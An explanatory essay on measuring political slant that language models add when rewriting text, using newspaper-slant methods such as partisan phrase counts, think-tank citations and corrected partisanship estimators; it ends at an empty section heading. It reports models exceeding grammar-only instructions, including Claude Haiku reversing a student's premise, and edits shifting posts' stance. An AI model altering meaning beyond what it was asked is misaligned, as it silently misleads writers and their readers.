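# Measuring the political slant that language models add when they rewrite text, with the tools of media economics

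## What does it mean for a rewrite to add political slant?

Political slant is the degree to which a text's wording, emphasis and selection of material resemble or favour one political side. Economists have measured it in American newspapers since the 2000s, often by comparing what the papers print with what members of Congress say. Slant can also be studied in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People give a model a text they already have (the source text) and ask for a cleaner, shorter or livelier version (the rewrite), which may have a slightly different slant.

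American limits on who may own newspapers and broadcasters rest partly on the belief that owners shape the viewpoints that reach the public, so that varied news requires varied owners. If papers mostly lean the way their readers lean, such limits do much less for variety. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) had this policy question in mind in *What Drives Media Slant?*, which scored 433 daily papers automatically. Earlier researchers had read and coded articles by hand, which kept their samples small. The politics of potential readers explained roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant between papers. The identity of the owner explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

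### How common AI editing has become

More than a billion people use language models every week, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Newsrooms use them too. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers put online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly machine-written, with a rate of 9.3% at papers with a circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles, and most of the flagged pieces mixed human and machine passages. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found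 that seven disclosed any use of AI.

A detector cannot show whether a model drafted a passage or reworked a reporter's own, so the evidence on editing comes from surveys. The Reuters Institute surveyed 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. Press Gazette reported that a third used AI tools for grammar or copy-editing, about a quarter for tasks such as summarising, and 15% for writing first drafts. Use has probably grown since. Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026) found that 54% of journalists in Australia used generative AI, up from 37% in 2024. Summarising documents (50%) and proofreading (39%) were among the top uses. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reported that only 21% of nearly 1,900 journalists across 19 markets said they used no AI, down from 33%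 a year earlier. The last two surveys come from companies that serve the public-relations trade, and the journalists who answer them may not be typical.

Social platforms have built rewriting into their products. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, YouTube's video summaries and the feature on X that explains other people's posts. After more than two years, LinkedIn replaced its tool with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026).

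### An invented example

The American federal tax on inherited estates is a convenient test case because the parties call it by different names. Conservative opponents of the tax coined "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro found that in Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers split in the same way, but less sharply. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year, compared with 1.3 times as often at the more conservative *Washington Times*.

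Suppose a reporter writes this paragraph:

> The Senate will vote next week on a bill to repeal the death tax. "They taxed my father's income for fifty years, and now they want to tax his funeral," said Ruth Keller, who raises cattle on land he left her. The tax forces some heirs to sell land to pay it.

The reporter asks a model to improve the writing and keep the meaning, and gets this back:

> The Senate will vote next week on a bill to repeal the estate tax. "They taxed my father's income for fifty years," said Ruth Keller, who raises cattle on land that he left her. The tax may force some heirs to sell land to pay it.

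Each change removes something that helped the tax's opponents. The rewrite drops their name for the tax, cuts the half of Keller's sentence that contained her complaint, and uses "may" where the original asserted that heirs have to sell land. An editor could defend every change, since "estate tax" is the name in the federal tax code, the quotation is tighter, and the reporter offered no evidence that anyone has had to sell land. A reader who saw only the rewrite would have no way to know about the changes.

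### What slant is not

Nothing in the rewrite is false. Slant and factual accuracy are separate properties, and scholars of the press have long treated them that way. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1973 definition of bias as an imbalance of coverage rather than a departure from truth. A rewrite can also introduce an error without adding slant. If the model had moved the Senate vote to next month, the paragraph would be wrong but would lean no further to either side.

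Stance is the position a text takes for or against a named target, such as repeal of the estate tax. Stance often matches slant, but a columnist who writes "Keep the death tax" takes the Democrats' side in the Republicans' vocabulary. A news report can also slant without taking a position on repeal, by quoting three ranchers who oppose the tax and no one who supports it.

Much of the research on political bias in language models uses questionnaires to measure the opinions models state when asked, but these opinions only loosely predict how the same models change other people's writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models for statements on contested topics and also had them improve human-written posts on those topics. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and how its edits shifted the posts was moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models spoke favourably when asked, but their edits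 tended to move posts against it.

### How much freedom each kind of rewriting leaves

Copy-editing leaves the least room for change. The editor corrects errors, makes small, targeted changes and otherwise keeps the author's voice. Under that instruction a model should not change Keller's quotation, though it might still change the name of the tax as if it were an error.

However, models do not reliably limit their edits to what the instruction asks for. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three commercial models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. One prompt asked only for grammar fixes. A student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion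 that America is not ready. The expert's comments may have led the model to edit more than grammar, but comments on a draft do not justify reversing its premise.

A paraphrase keeps the content of a text but may change any of its words. It could replace "death tax" or "forces", but it should still convey all of Keller's complaint.

A summary can also change the content. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to summarise news articles in about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The average article in Russell and colleagues' newspaper sample is 787 tokens long, so a summary of that length would leave out about seven-eighths of it, and the model has to select what to keep. Kennedy and colleagues warn that emphasis or tone may shift even where the facts survive. They also use an earlier distinction between lexical bias, which is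 in the choice of words, and informational bias, which is in what a text includes. Swapping "death tax" for "estate tax" is a lexical change, while dropping half of Keller's sentence is an informational one, and summarising consists largely of such cuts.

Drafting from notes leaves the most choices to the model, which must also decide on the order, the opening and the connecting argument. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes this practice at Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*. Reporters there send their material to an "AI rewrite specialist", who has a version of ChatGPT turn it into an article and then checks the result with the reporter. The newsroom has found that errors are most likely in quotations. Its checks are for accuracy, so an article can pass all of them even if it omits Keller's best line.

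### Added slant as a difference between two scores

Suppose some procedure S gives any text a slant score, with higher numbers for texts that lean more towards the Republicans. The slant that a rewrite adds is then

added slant = S(rewrite) − S(source text).

If the reporter's paragraph scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model's version scored 0.55, the added slant would be −0.15, a move towards the Democrats. Both the paragraph and the scores are invented. Tsirtsis and colleagues do the same subtraction with stance. They score the original post and the edited post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and call the difference the bias.

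"Added" is slightly misleading, because the model may have removed slant. The estate-tax rewrite could have a negative score and still be the fairer of the two paragraphs. The subtraction measures how far the text moved and in which direction, but not whether it should have moved. It also counts every change in the score as a change in slant made by the model, which is right only if S responds to politics and not to, say, the length of a quotation.

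Even so, the newspaper studies never had a source text whose score they could subtract. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index lets them compare papers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. Nobody has the article that the *Washington Post* would have printed if it had no slant. Papers also differ in what they cover and for whom, and those differences can show up in a score as political slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because its score lay more than 13 standard deviations from the average. The phrase "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker, made up a large share of the phrases behind that score. When a model edits a *Defender* article, the phrase is already in the source text. If the model leaves it alone, the phrase contributes to both scores and largely cancels out.

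The students also revised their own drafts after reading the same expert comments, so their revisions are a rough guide to what a human writer would have done with the text. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in much the same direction.

Drafting from notes loses most of this advantage, because a slant score for a page of fragments means little. Hannah Drown, a Cleveland reporter, told CJR that a story from the rewrite desk is "not going to look exactly like I would have written it". The version she would have written does not exist, so anyone measuring the desk's output has the same problem as the newspaper economists, with no original article to compare it to.

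### Two ways to produce the score

Nakov and colleagues list several ways researchers have scored news outlets, including by who follows them on social media. A rewrite has no followers, so it has to be scored from its text, and there are two main ways to do that.

One way to measure slant is by how closely a text resembles politicians' language. A phrase measure counts partisan phrases, which one party's politicians use much more often than the other's, and scores a text by which party's language it more closely resembles. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe their index as an estimate of how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

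The other is to classify the position a text takes. A stance classifier is trained on texts that people have labelled as for or against a target, and scores a new text by how closely it resembles each group. Researchers also use a general language model as a judge, prompting it to rate the text directly. Kennedy and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which labelled each summary left, center or right.

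The choice matters even for a three-sentence paragraph. A classifier that measures stance on repealing the tax might detect the lost half of Keller's sentence, and perhaps the "may". A count of partisan phrases would detect the change from "death tax" to "estate tax", but probably nothing else.

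## How do economists read slant from a newspaper's phrases and citations?

A researcher has to decide which phrases are partisan before counting them. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 Congressional Record, the official record of debates in the US House and Senate, for phrases that one party used much more than the other. They then estimated how the use of each phrase varies with a politician's ideology, and used those estimates to place newspapers on the same ideological scale.

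### Choosing 1,000 phrases

Their scripts identified the speaker of each passage and left out procedural speech and letters or reports that members had inserted. They also deleted very common words and cut the others down to their stems, so "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror" and counted as one phrase. They then counted how often each speaker used each phrase of two or three words.

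There were millions of these phrases, far too many to search for in newspapers, so Gentzkow and Shapiro first kept only those that appeared in a moderate number of headlines. For two-word phrases, that meant between 200 and 15,000 headlines from 2000 to 2005. This removed stock phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time", which newspapers almost never print, and everyday phrases such as "third quarter".

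They then ranked the remaining phrases with Pearson's chi-square statistic, which measures how unevenly the two parties use a phrase. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Then

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

The statistic is zero when the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech, because R·D′ then equals D·R′. It grows as the shares diverge, and for a given imbalance it is larger for common phrases. A plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would fill the top of the list with phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

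The textbook version of the statistic also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which does not affect the ranking. If both parties had spoken the same amount, "death tax", with its 365 Republican and 35 Democratic uses, would score about 272 in this version. "Estate tax" would score about 92, and a phrase that one Republican used once would score 1.

Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the top 500 phrases of each length. The parties chose many of these phrases deliberately. In a 2005 memo on President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts." "Private accounts" heads the Democratic list of two-word phrases, and "personal accounts" is high on the Republican one.

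Other phrases mostly reflect what members happened to be discussing that year. The Republican list includes "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry", and the Democratic list includes "credit card" and "Rosa Parks". The Monkey Cage (2007), a political science blog, praised the method but noted that such a measure makes it hard to tell what kind of bias a newspaper has. The same problem arises with rewrites, since a model that shortened "natural gas" to "gas" would remove a Republican phrase from the count, though few readers would call that a political edit.

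### From counts to a score

The next step needs a number for each politician's ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the share of the two-party vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004. Call this y. They also needed a frequency f for each phrase, and they defined it as the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the 1,000 tracked phrases. For each phrase they fitted a straight line across the members of Congress:

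f = a + b·y

The intercept a is the predicted frequency for a member whose constituency gave Bush no votes. The slope b is the predicted change in frequency from that constituency to one where Bush won every vote. The slope is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas favour and negative for those that members from Democratic areas favour.

A newspaper has no constituency, so its y is unknown, but its phrase frequencies are not. The paper's score is the value of y at which the 1,000 lines come closest to those frequencies, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors. That value is

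score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

with both sums running over all the phrases. A phrase with a slope of zero adds nothing, however often the paper prints it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro used two online archives to count the newspaper articles from 2005 that contained each phrase, leaving out opinion pieces and Associated Press stories where they could. On average, a paper used the tracked phrases more than 13,000 times that year.

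### A worked example

Suppose that only two of the 1,000 phrases, the two names for the estate tax, have slopes far enough from zero to affect the result. All the numbers here are invented, and the frequencies are uses per 100 tracked phrases.

| Phrase | a | b | Source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| "estate tax" | 9 | −6 | 5 | 7 |

For the source text, the score is

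[8(6 − 1) + (−6)(5 − 9)] / (8² + 6²) = (40 + 24) / 100 = 0.64

and for the rewrite it is

[8(3 − 1) + (−6)(7 − 9)] / 100 = (16 + 12) / 100 = 0.28

The source text's use of "death tax" and "estate tax" roughly matches that of a member of Congress whose district gave Bush 64% of the vote. The rewrite's use is closer to that of a member whose district gave him 28%, so the added slant is −0.36. Per 100 tracked phrases, each extra "death tax" raises the score by 0.08 and each extra "estate tax" lowers it by 0.06, so replacing one "death tax" with "estate tax" lowers the score by 0.14.

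Real newspapers' scores are much closer together than this. They averaged about 0.47 in the study, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The example also needs a source text with at least 100 tracked phrases, which usually means a large batch of articles. The reporter's paragraph about the Senate vote has only one, "death tax", so that phrase's frequency is 100 per 100 tracked phrases. With the coefficients above, the paragraph scores 8.46 and the model's version, with its single "estate tax", scores −5.54. Neither score is possible as a share of the vote. Pooling many texts before scoring them brings the scores back into a sensible range. Small counts also cause sampling error, which can look like partisanship.

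### When the tracked phrases vanish

A model could also avoid both names and write "the federal tax on inheritances". If a rewrite contains no tracked phrases, its score depends on what the researcher divides the counts by.

Gentzkow and Shapiro divide each phrase's count by the total count for all tracked phrases. This rewrite contains none of them, so every frequency is zero divided by zero and the score is undefined. The problem hardly arises with a year of a newspaper's output, since even papers in the bottom quarter by circulation used the phrases more than 4,000 times on average.

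Dividing by the length of the text instead would give every rewrite a score. The researcher would have to estimate a and b again in the new units, but the old values are good enough to show what happens. With every frequency at zero, the formula gives

[8(0 − 1) + (−6)(0 − 9)] / 100 = (−8 + 54) / 100 = 0.46

A pancake recipe would also score 0.46, so that score doesn't show that the text is moderate. Any text with none of the phrases gets the same score, which depends only on the coefficients. If the intercept for "estate tax" were 14 instead of 9, the recipe would score 0.76 and look solidly Republican.

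This could badly mislead a study of rewriting. If a model avoids every tracked phrase but leaves each writer's argument as one-sided as before, source texts at 0.64 would seem to move left to 0.46, and those at 0.28 right to 0.46. The researcher would conclude that the model moderates both sides, when it has only removed the phrases used to measure slant. A study should treat rewrites without tracked phrases as missing data and report how many there are.

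Using shares of tracked phrases avoids the false constant, but shares can mislead when only some of the phrases disappear. Suppose a model shortens the source text in the example. It leaves everything about the tax unchanged, including all 11 uses of the two tax names, and cuts 50 of the other 89 tracked phrases. "Death tax" is now 12 per 100 tracked phrases and "estate tax" 10 per 100, so the score rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

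### How well the score works for newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the formula on members of Congress, whose ideology they already knew. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bush vote. Squaring that gives 37%, the share of the variation in scores that reflects ideology. They treated the other 63% as noise and assumed that newspaper scores are about as noisy.

Newspapers have no known true slant to check the measure against, so Gentzkow and Shapiro compared it with ratings from Mondo Times, a website where readers place papers on a scale from liberal to conservative. The correlation was 0.40 among papers with at least 25,000 uses of the tracked phrases. A perfect match was unlikely because most papers had only a few ratings and readers were judging the opinion pages as well as the news, but 0.40 is still modest.

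They also checked by hand where seven of the phrases appeared. About 71% of the hits were news stories the paper produced itself, and 22% were opinion pieces or possibly opinion pieces. About half of the hits for "death tax" were opinion, and 36% of its uses were inside quotation marks, compared with 10% for the seven phrases together. A paper's score therefore depends partly on whom it quotes. A model that edits only the reporter's own sentences would not change those quoted uses.

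Noise matters less across hundreds of papers, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could use the score to compare the influence of readers with that of owners. Their results suggest that papers mostly print what their customers like. Papers scored about 0.015 higher where Bush's share of the local vote was 10 points higher. Papers with the same owner tended to have similar scores, with a correlation of 0.29, but owners tend to hold papers in the same region, where readers vote alike. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for the state and the local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09, which chance could explain. They also estimated that the average paper would earn the most profit with a slant of 0.460, which is close to the actual average of 0.473.

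However, the score averages over every topic a newspaper covers, so it could miss an owner's influence on a few of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention research that found newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Averaging over everything a language model edits could also hide a lean on one topic.

The method does not depend on the US Congress. Casarin, Peruzzi and Steel (2023), in *Media Bias and Polarization through the Lens of a Markov Switching Latent Space Network Model*, computed a similar text score for news outlets in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They combined it with data on which outlets shared commenters on Facebook, and the resulting estimates agreed well with an outside survey of the outlets' leanings.

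### Scoring outlets by the think tanks they cite

Five years before the phrase index, *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) used citations to measure slant. It counted how often 20 American news outlets cited think tanks and other policy groups, and compared this with how often members of Congress cited the same groups in their speeches. If the *New York Times* cites one group twice as often as another, it gets the score of a legislator who does the same.

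The legislators' scores came from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group that rates members of Congress by their votes. After adjustments to make years and chambers comparable, the average Republican scored 16 and the average Democrat 84. A higher score therefore means a more liberal legislator, the reverse of the phrase score.

Research assistants, about half of them Bush supporters and half Gore supporters, counted a citation of a group only if the speaker or reporter treated the group as a disinterested expert. They left out citations that criticised the group or gave it a political label, as in "the conservative Heritage Foundation", and bare reports of its activities, such as a lawsuit or an annual convention.

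The statistical model gives each group two numbers. One, v, is its appeal for reasons other than ideology, such as a reputation for good research. The other, w, is how much that appeal grows as the person citing becomes more liberal. When a legislator with ADA score x cites some group, the probability that it is group j is

exp(v_j + w_j·x) / Σ exp(v_k + w_k·x)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Groseclose and Milyo applied the same formula to news outlets, with an unknown score in place of x, and found the values that made all the observed citations most likely.

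In an invented example with two groups, the Heritage Foundation has v = 0 and w = 0, as in the actual study, and a liberal institute has v = −2 and w = 0.04, close to the study's w estimate of 0.038 for the Brookings Institution. A legislator with a score of 50 then cites the two equally often. An outlet that cites the institute 20 times and Heritage 10 times has a score of (ln 2 + 2) / 0.04, or about 67. If a model rewrites the articles and drops five of the Heritage citations, the ratio becomes four to one and the score rises to about 85. If it drops all ten Heritage citations, no finite score fits. If it drops every citation of both groups, the score can't be estimated, just as with vanished phrases.

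Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of that, and the average was 62.6. The *New York Times* scored 73.7, about the same as the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. Only Fox News' *Special Report*, at 39.7, and the *Washington Times*, at 35.4, scored to the right. The most liberal outlet was the *Wall Street Journal*, at 85.1. The study covered only news, not the *Journal*'s conservative editorial page, and Groseclose and Milyo cited other evidence that the paper's news pages lean left.

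Some of the groups' positions were odd too. The legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, which makes a group that few would call conservative look centrist. Conservatives often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill, and one Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress.

### Do reporters cite for the same reasons as politicians?

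Most of the criticism concerns the assumption that v and w are the same for reporters as for legislators. *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued that journalists cite think tanks to inform their audiences, and doubted that politicians do so for the same reason. If their reasons differ, the two sets of citations do not measure the same thing.

Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, describes how reporters and politicians could cite different groups for reasons other than reporters' political views. Reporters often call an expert to explain a technical point and see no need for an opposing voice. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist groups, reporters will cite those groups more than politicians do. Marketing could have a similar effect. The Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into persuading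 legislators, and if that works, Congress will cite it more than the press does. The model would score these differences as liberal bias in the press.

Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about expertise, the criticism they said they heard most often. They replied that the error could run in either direction. If reporters care more about quality than politicians do, but the conservative groups are the better ones, the method makes the press look more conservative than it is. When they also added controls for how scholarly a group is, such as whether its staff have titles like "fellow" or "economist", the average outlet's score moved by less than three points.

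Nyhan was not persuaded, because conservative think tanks had deliberately copied the look of scholarly institutions. The controls put the Family Research Council in the same category as the RAND Corporation. These controls do seem too crude to settle the matter, and an error that could go either way could still be large.

Groseclose defended the method again in *Left Turn*, a 2011 book based on the study, saying that the citation scores agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase scores. Nyhan found that only six outlets had both scores, with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation rises to 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose preferred to leave out, but falls to −0.90 if the *Washington Times* is left out instead. Six outlets are too few to show that the two methods agree.

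In an online exchange that year, Groseclose also suggested that journalists are about two-thirds interested in persuading people and one-third in informing them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assumptions Built into the Proof of Media Bias* (2011) objected that he based this estimate on the assumption that his analysis is correct.

Another weakness is that the citations cover different periods. Those from Congress run from 1993 to 2002, but those from the *Wall Street Journal* cover four months of 2002. After the attacks of September 2001, reporters quoted the Bush administration constantly. Nyhan notes that a reporter who balanced an official with someone from Amnesty International would look liberal, because the official does not count as a think tank. Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, reanalysed the data in four-year windows and found that all the outlets he studied looked more moderate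 or more conservative in the later periods.

Groseclose and Milyo answer the complaint that their list of groups might itself lean left or right by noting that their method only compares citations in the press with citations in Congress. A list with too many conservative groups would raise the share of conservative citations in both.

Even a perfect comparison with Congress would not show that the political centre is the right standard. Nyhan argues that positions away from the centre can also be true. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* adds that the model attributes all the bias to the media and none to the legislators or advocacy groups it compares them with.

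Nyhan recommended the phrase index as a better starting point. Gelman (2011), in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, described the index as a generalisation of the citation method, but it depends on a similar assumption. A newspaper's score is right on average only if the differences between its language and that of Congress are unrelated to the slopes. The *Chicago Defender* breaks that condition because it uses "African American" so often.

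The objection about expertise applies to rewrites in a different form, because a model that shortens an article may keep the best-known source and cut the others. If the best-known groups in the articles tend to be liberal, the rewrites will score as more liberal than the originals even if the model doesn't choose sources by their politics.

### Changed wording and dropped experts

Suppose an article about the estate tax quotes an economist from the Heritage Foundation and another from the Brookings Institution. If a model changes "death tax" to "estate tax" throughout but still quotes both economists, the phrase score moves towards the Democrats and the citation score does not change.

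If the model drops the Heritage economist but keeps the rest of the wording, the citation score moves in the liberal direction. The phrase score changes only if the lost passage contained tracked phrases. Cutting a remark that used "death tax" would remove a tracked phrase, but cutting one that said the levy discourages saving might not.

A much smaller edit can also change the citation score. If the model adds the word "conservative" before "Heritage Foundation", the citation no longer counts, which has the same effect on the score as deleting it. Groseclose and Milyo defended this rule by arguing that labelling one side's experts more than the other's is itself a form of bias. When they put the labelled citations back in, the *New York Times* score fell by 3.8 points, because the paper labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones. But a model could cut the Heritage economist's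 argument from four sentences to a vague half-sentence without changing the count, as long as the economist still appeared as an expert.

Both methods would miss some edits. A model that condensed a day's news and left out one party's scandal might not remove any think tank citations or tracked phrases. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, group the two methods together and separate them from studies of how heavily outlets cover particular topics, such as scandals in each party.

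Citations are also scarce. Groseclose and Milyo wanted at least 300 for each outlet, and for the *New York Times* they used ten months of news. Most single articles would have too few to score. Ruth Keller, the rancher in the reporter's paragraph, would not count as a citation because she does not belong to a think tank.

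## Why can phrase counts show partisanship that is not there?

When a phrase is rare, chance alone can put most of its uses on one side. If three members of Congress mention a certain bridge in a year and all happen to be Republicans, the bridge looks like a Republican subject. A large vocabulary contains thousands of phrases like this, and together they can make two groups who talk the same way seem to talk differently. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) found that this error had hidden the sharpest rise in partisan language in Congress since the 1870s.

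### Guessing a party from one phrase

The 2010 phrase index places a newspaper on a scale between the parties, while the 2019 paper measures how far apart the parties are. Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship as the probability that an observer can expect to assign to a speaker's true party after hearing the speaker say one phrase. The observer knows how often each party uses every phrase and starts with even odds on whether the speaker is a Republican or a Democrat.

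Let r_j be phrase j's share of everything Republicans say, and d_j its share of everything Democrats say. After hearing phrase j, the observer puts the probability of a Republican at

ρ_j = r_j / (r_j + d_j)

and partisanship is

π = ½ Σ r_j·ρ_j + ½ Σ d_j·(1 − ρ_j)

with both sums running over all the phrases. The first half covers Republican speakers and the second half Democratic ones. If the parties use every phrase equally often, each ρ is ½ and π is 0.5, so the observer has learned nothing. If they have no phrases in common, π is 1.

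For example, when Republicans used either "death tax" or "estate tax" in the 2005 counts, they chose "death tax" 89% of the time, while Democrats chose it 15% of the time. If speakers used only these two phrases, an observer who heard "death tax" would be 85% sure the speaker was a Republican, and one who heard "estate tax" would be 88% sure the speaker was a Democrat. Partisanship would be 0.77, which is lower than either figure because some speakers use the other party's preferred name.

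### Two speakers and four phrases

Researchers don't know the true shares, so they have to estimate them. The obvious method, plugging the observed shares into the formula, works well when each phrase has hundreds of uses but fails badly when phrases have few.

Suppose there are four phrases, A, B, C and D, and both parties are equally likely to use each of them, so the true π is 0.5. One Republican says A and B, and one Democrat says B and C.

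| Phrase | Republican share | Democratic share | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| B | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| C | 0 | ½ | 0 |

Neither speaker said D, so it drops out. The plug-in estimate is

½(½·1 + ½·½) + ½(½·½ + ½·1) = 0.75

The estimate is too high because the only evidence that A is a Republican phrase is its use by the same Republican whose party the observer is trying to guess.

Averaging the results of repeated experiments would not help. The plug-in estimate is 0.5 if the two speakers happen to choose the same phrases, but it can never be lower, so no underestimates cancel the overestimates. If each speaker picks two phrases at random, with repeats allowed, the estimate averages 0.79.

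More speech does help. When the parties have identical habits and speak the same amount, the plug-in estimate averages

0.5 + (K − 1) / (2(N − 1))

where N is the total number of phrases spoken and K is the number of different phrases among them. If the two parties in the example spoke 1,000 phrases between them and used all four, the average would be 0.5015. What matters is how much speech there is for each different phrase.

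Members of Congress speak a lot, but they use so many different phrases that many come up only a handful of times in a two-year Congress. Gentzkow and colleagues tracked 508,352 two-word phrases over 72 Congresses, from 1873 to 2016. Members used them 287 million times, or about 4 million times in an average Congress. Dropping rare phrases did not remove the bias, which remained substantial and varied over time even when the researchers excluded 99% of the phrases.

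### Leaving the speaker out

One remedy is the leave-out estimator, which scores each speaker with values of ρ estimated only from the other speakers.

The leave-out estimate needs at least two speakers on each side, so we add a second Republican, who says A and D, and a second Democrat, who says C and D. The plug-in estimate for these four speeches is still 0.75. To score the first Republican, who said A and B, the observer learns only from the other three speakers. Among them, only a Republican said A and only a Democrat said B. The observer therefore gives the correct party a probability of 1 after hearing A and 0 after hearing B, for an average of 0.5. The other three speakers also score 0.5, so the leave-out estimate equals the truth.

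The example gives exactly 0.5 because of the phrases chosen. Other draws would give estimates above or below 0.5, but errors in both directions can cancel. A small bias remains because ρ is a ratio, and errors in its parts do not average out completely.

The leave-out estimator, however, can't adjust for other differences between speakers, such as region. Southerners and New Englanders use different phrases and tend to belong to different parties, so the estimator can count regional expressions as partisan, though few people would call them that. It also doesn't list the most partisan phrases.

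### Charging a price for party differences

Gentzkow and colleagues preferred an estimator that can do both. It gives each phrase an appeal to each speaker,

u_j = α_j + γ_j·x + φ_j·(1 if the speaker is a Republican, 0 if not)

and the speaker uses phrase j with probability exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_k). The formula has the same shape as Groseclose and Milyo's model of think tank citations. Here α is the phrase's general popularity, x stands for characteristics such as the speaker's state, gender and chamber, and φ is the effect of party.

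Without a penalty, the model would fit a phrase that only Republicans had used by making φ infinite. The penalised estimator prevents this by adding a penalty, λ_j·|φ_j|, to the measure of how badly the model fits the data. A party effect is then nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. In the example with two speakers, any λ of 0.5 or more keeps all the party effects at exactly zero, and the estimate of π is 0.5.

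A penalty can also shrink real differences. The penalised estimates for Congress are lower than the leave-out estimates. The researchers' sampling experiments suggest that the penalised estimates are slightly too low and the leave-out estimates slightly too high.

The statistical method comes from multinomial inverse regression, which Taddy introduced in 2013. The regression is "inverse" because it predicts phrases from party, although people usually want to predict party from phrases. The 2010 index also works in this direction, but it fits a separate line for each phrase. In a multinomial model, the phrases' shares of a speaker's words must add up to one, so each share depends on how much the speaker favors every other phrase. Fitting this model to half a million phrases at once would be infeasible, but Taddy later showed how to approximate it with a separate count model for each phrase,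 so that the work can be split among many computers. Taddy's earlier papers did not try to measure how much two groups' language differs, so they did not address the bias that such a measurement creates.

### A different history of Congress

To see how large the bias was, Gentzkow and colleagues reassigned the party labels at random and estimated partisanship again. With random labels, the true value is 0.5 in every year. The plug-in estimates were far above that, and they rose and fell over the decades along with the estimates for the real parties. Much of the apparent change in partisanship therefore reflected how much members had talked. Taken at face value, the estimates for the real parties implied that the parties' language had been much further apart in the past and that the recent increase was small. An index that Jensen and colleagues published in 2012 had given a similar picture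 of the past, and it was also far from its no-difference value when the labels were random.

The corrected estimators stay close to 0.5 on shuffled labels. On the real labels, they change little for more than a century and then rise steeply. An observer who heard a one-minute speech from 1873–75, which contains about 33 of the phrases, would on average assign a probability of 54% to the speaker's true party. The figure was 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

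The rise began around the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House with a platform called the Contract with America. Frank Luntz, whose later memo recommended "personal accounts", helped write it, using focus groups to find wording that voters liked. The timing is consistent with professional message-writing as the cause, though Gentzkow and colleagues say they cannot settle the question.

The researchers sorted phrases into 22 topics and found that most of the increase in partisanship came from how the parties talked about the same topic, as with the two names for the estate tax, rather than from which topics they chose. This is encouraging for measuring rewrites, because a model that edits an article usually keeps the topic and changes the wording. But the increase was also concentrated in a small minority of phrases, and even phrases at the 99th percentile of partisanship changed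 fairly little. A model could therefore reword most of an article without affecting the measure.

The phrases are also much better at separating the parties than at ranking members within them. Across all sessions, the correlation between how conservatively members spoke and how conservatively they voted was 0.54, but it fell to 0.13 after adjusting for party. A phrase score may not show whether a rewrite has turned a hard-line Republican text into a moderate Republican one.

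### Taking the model to local newspapers

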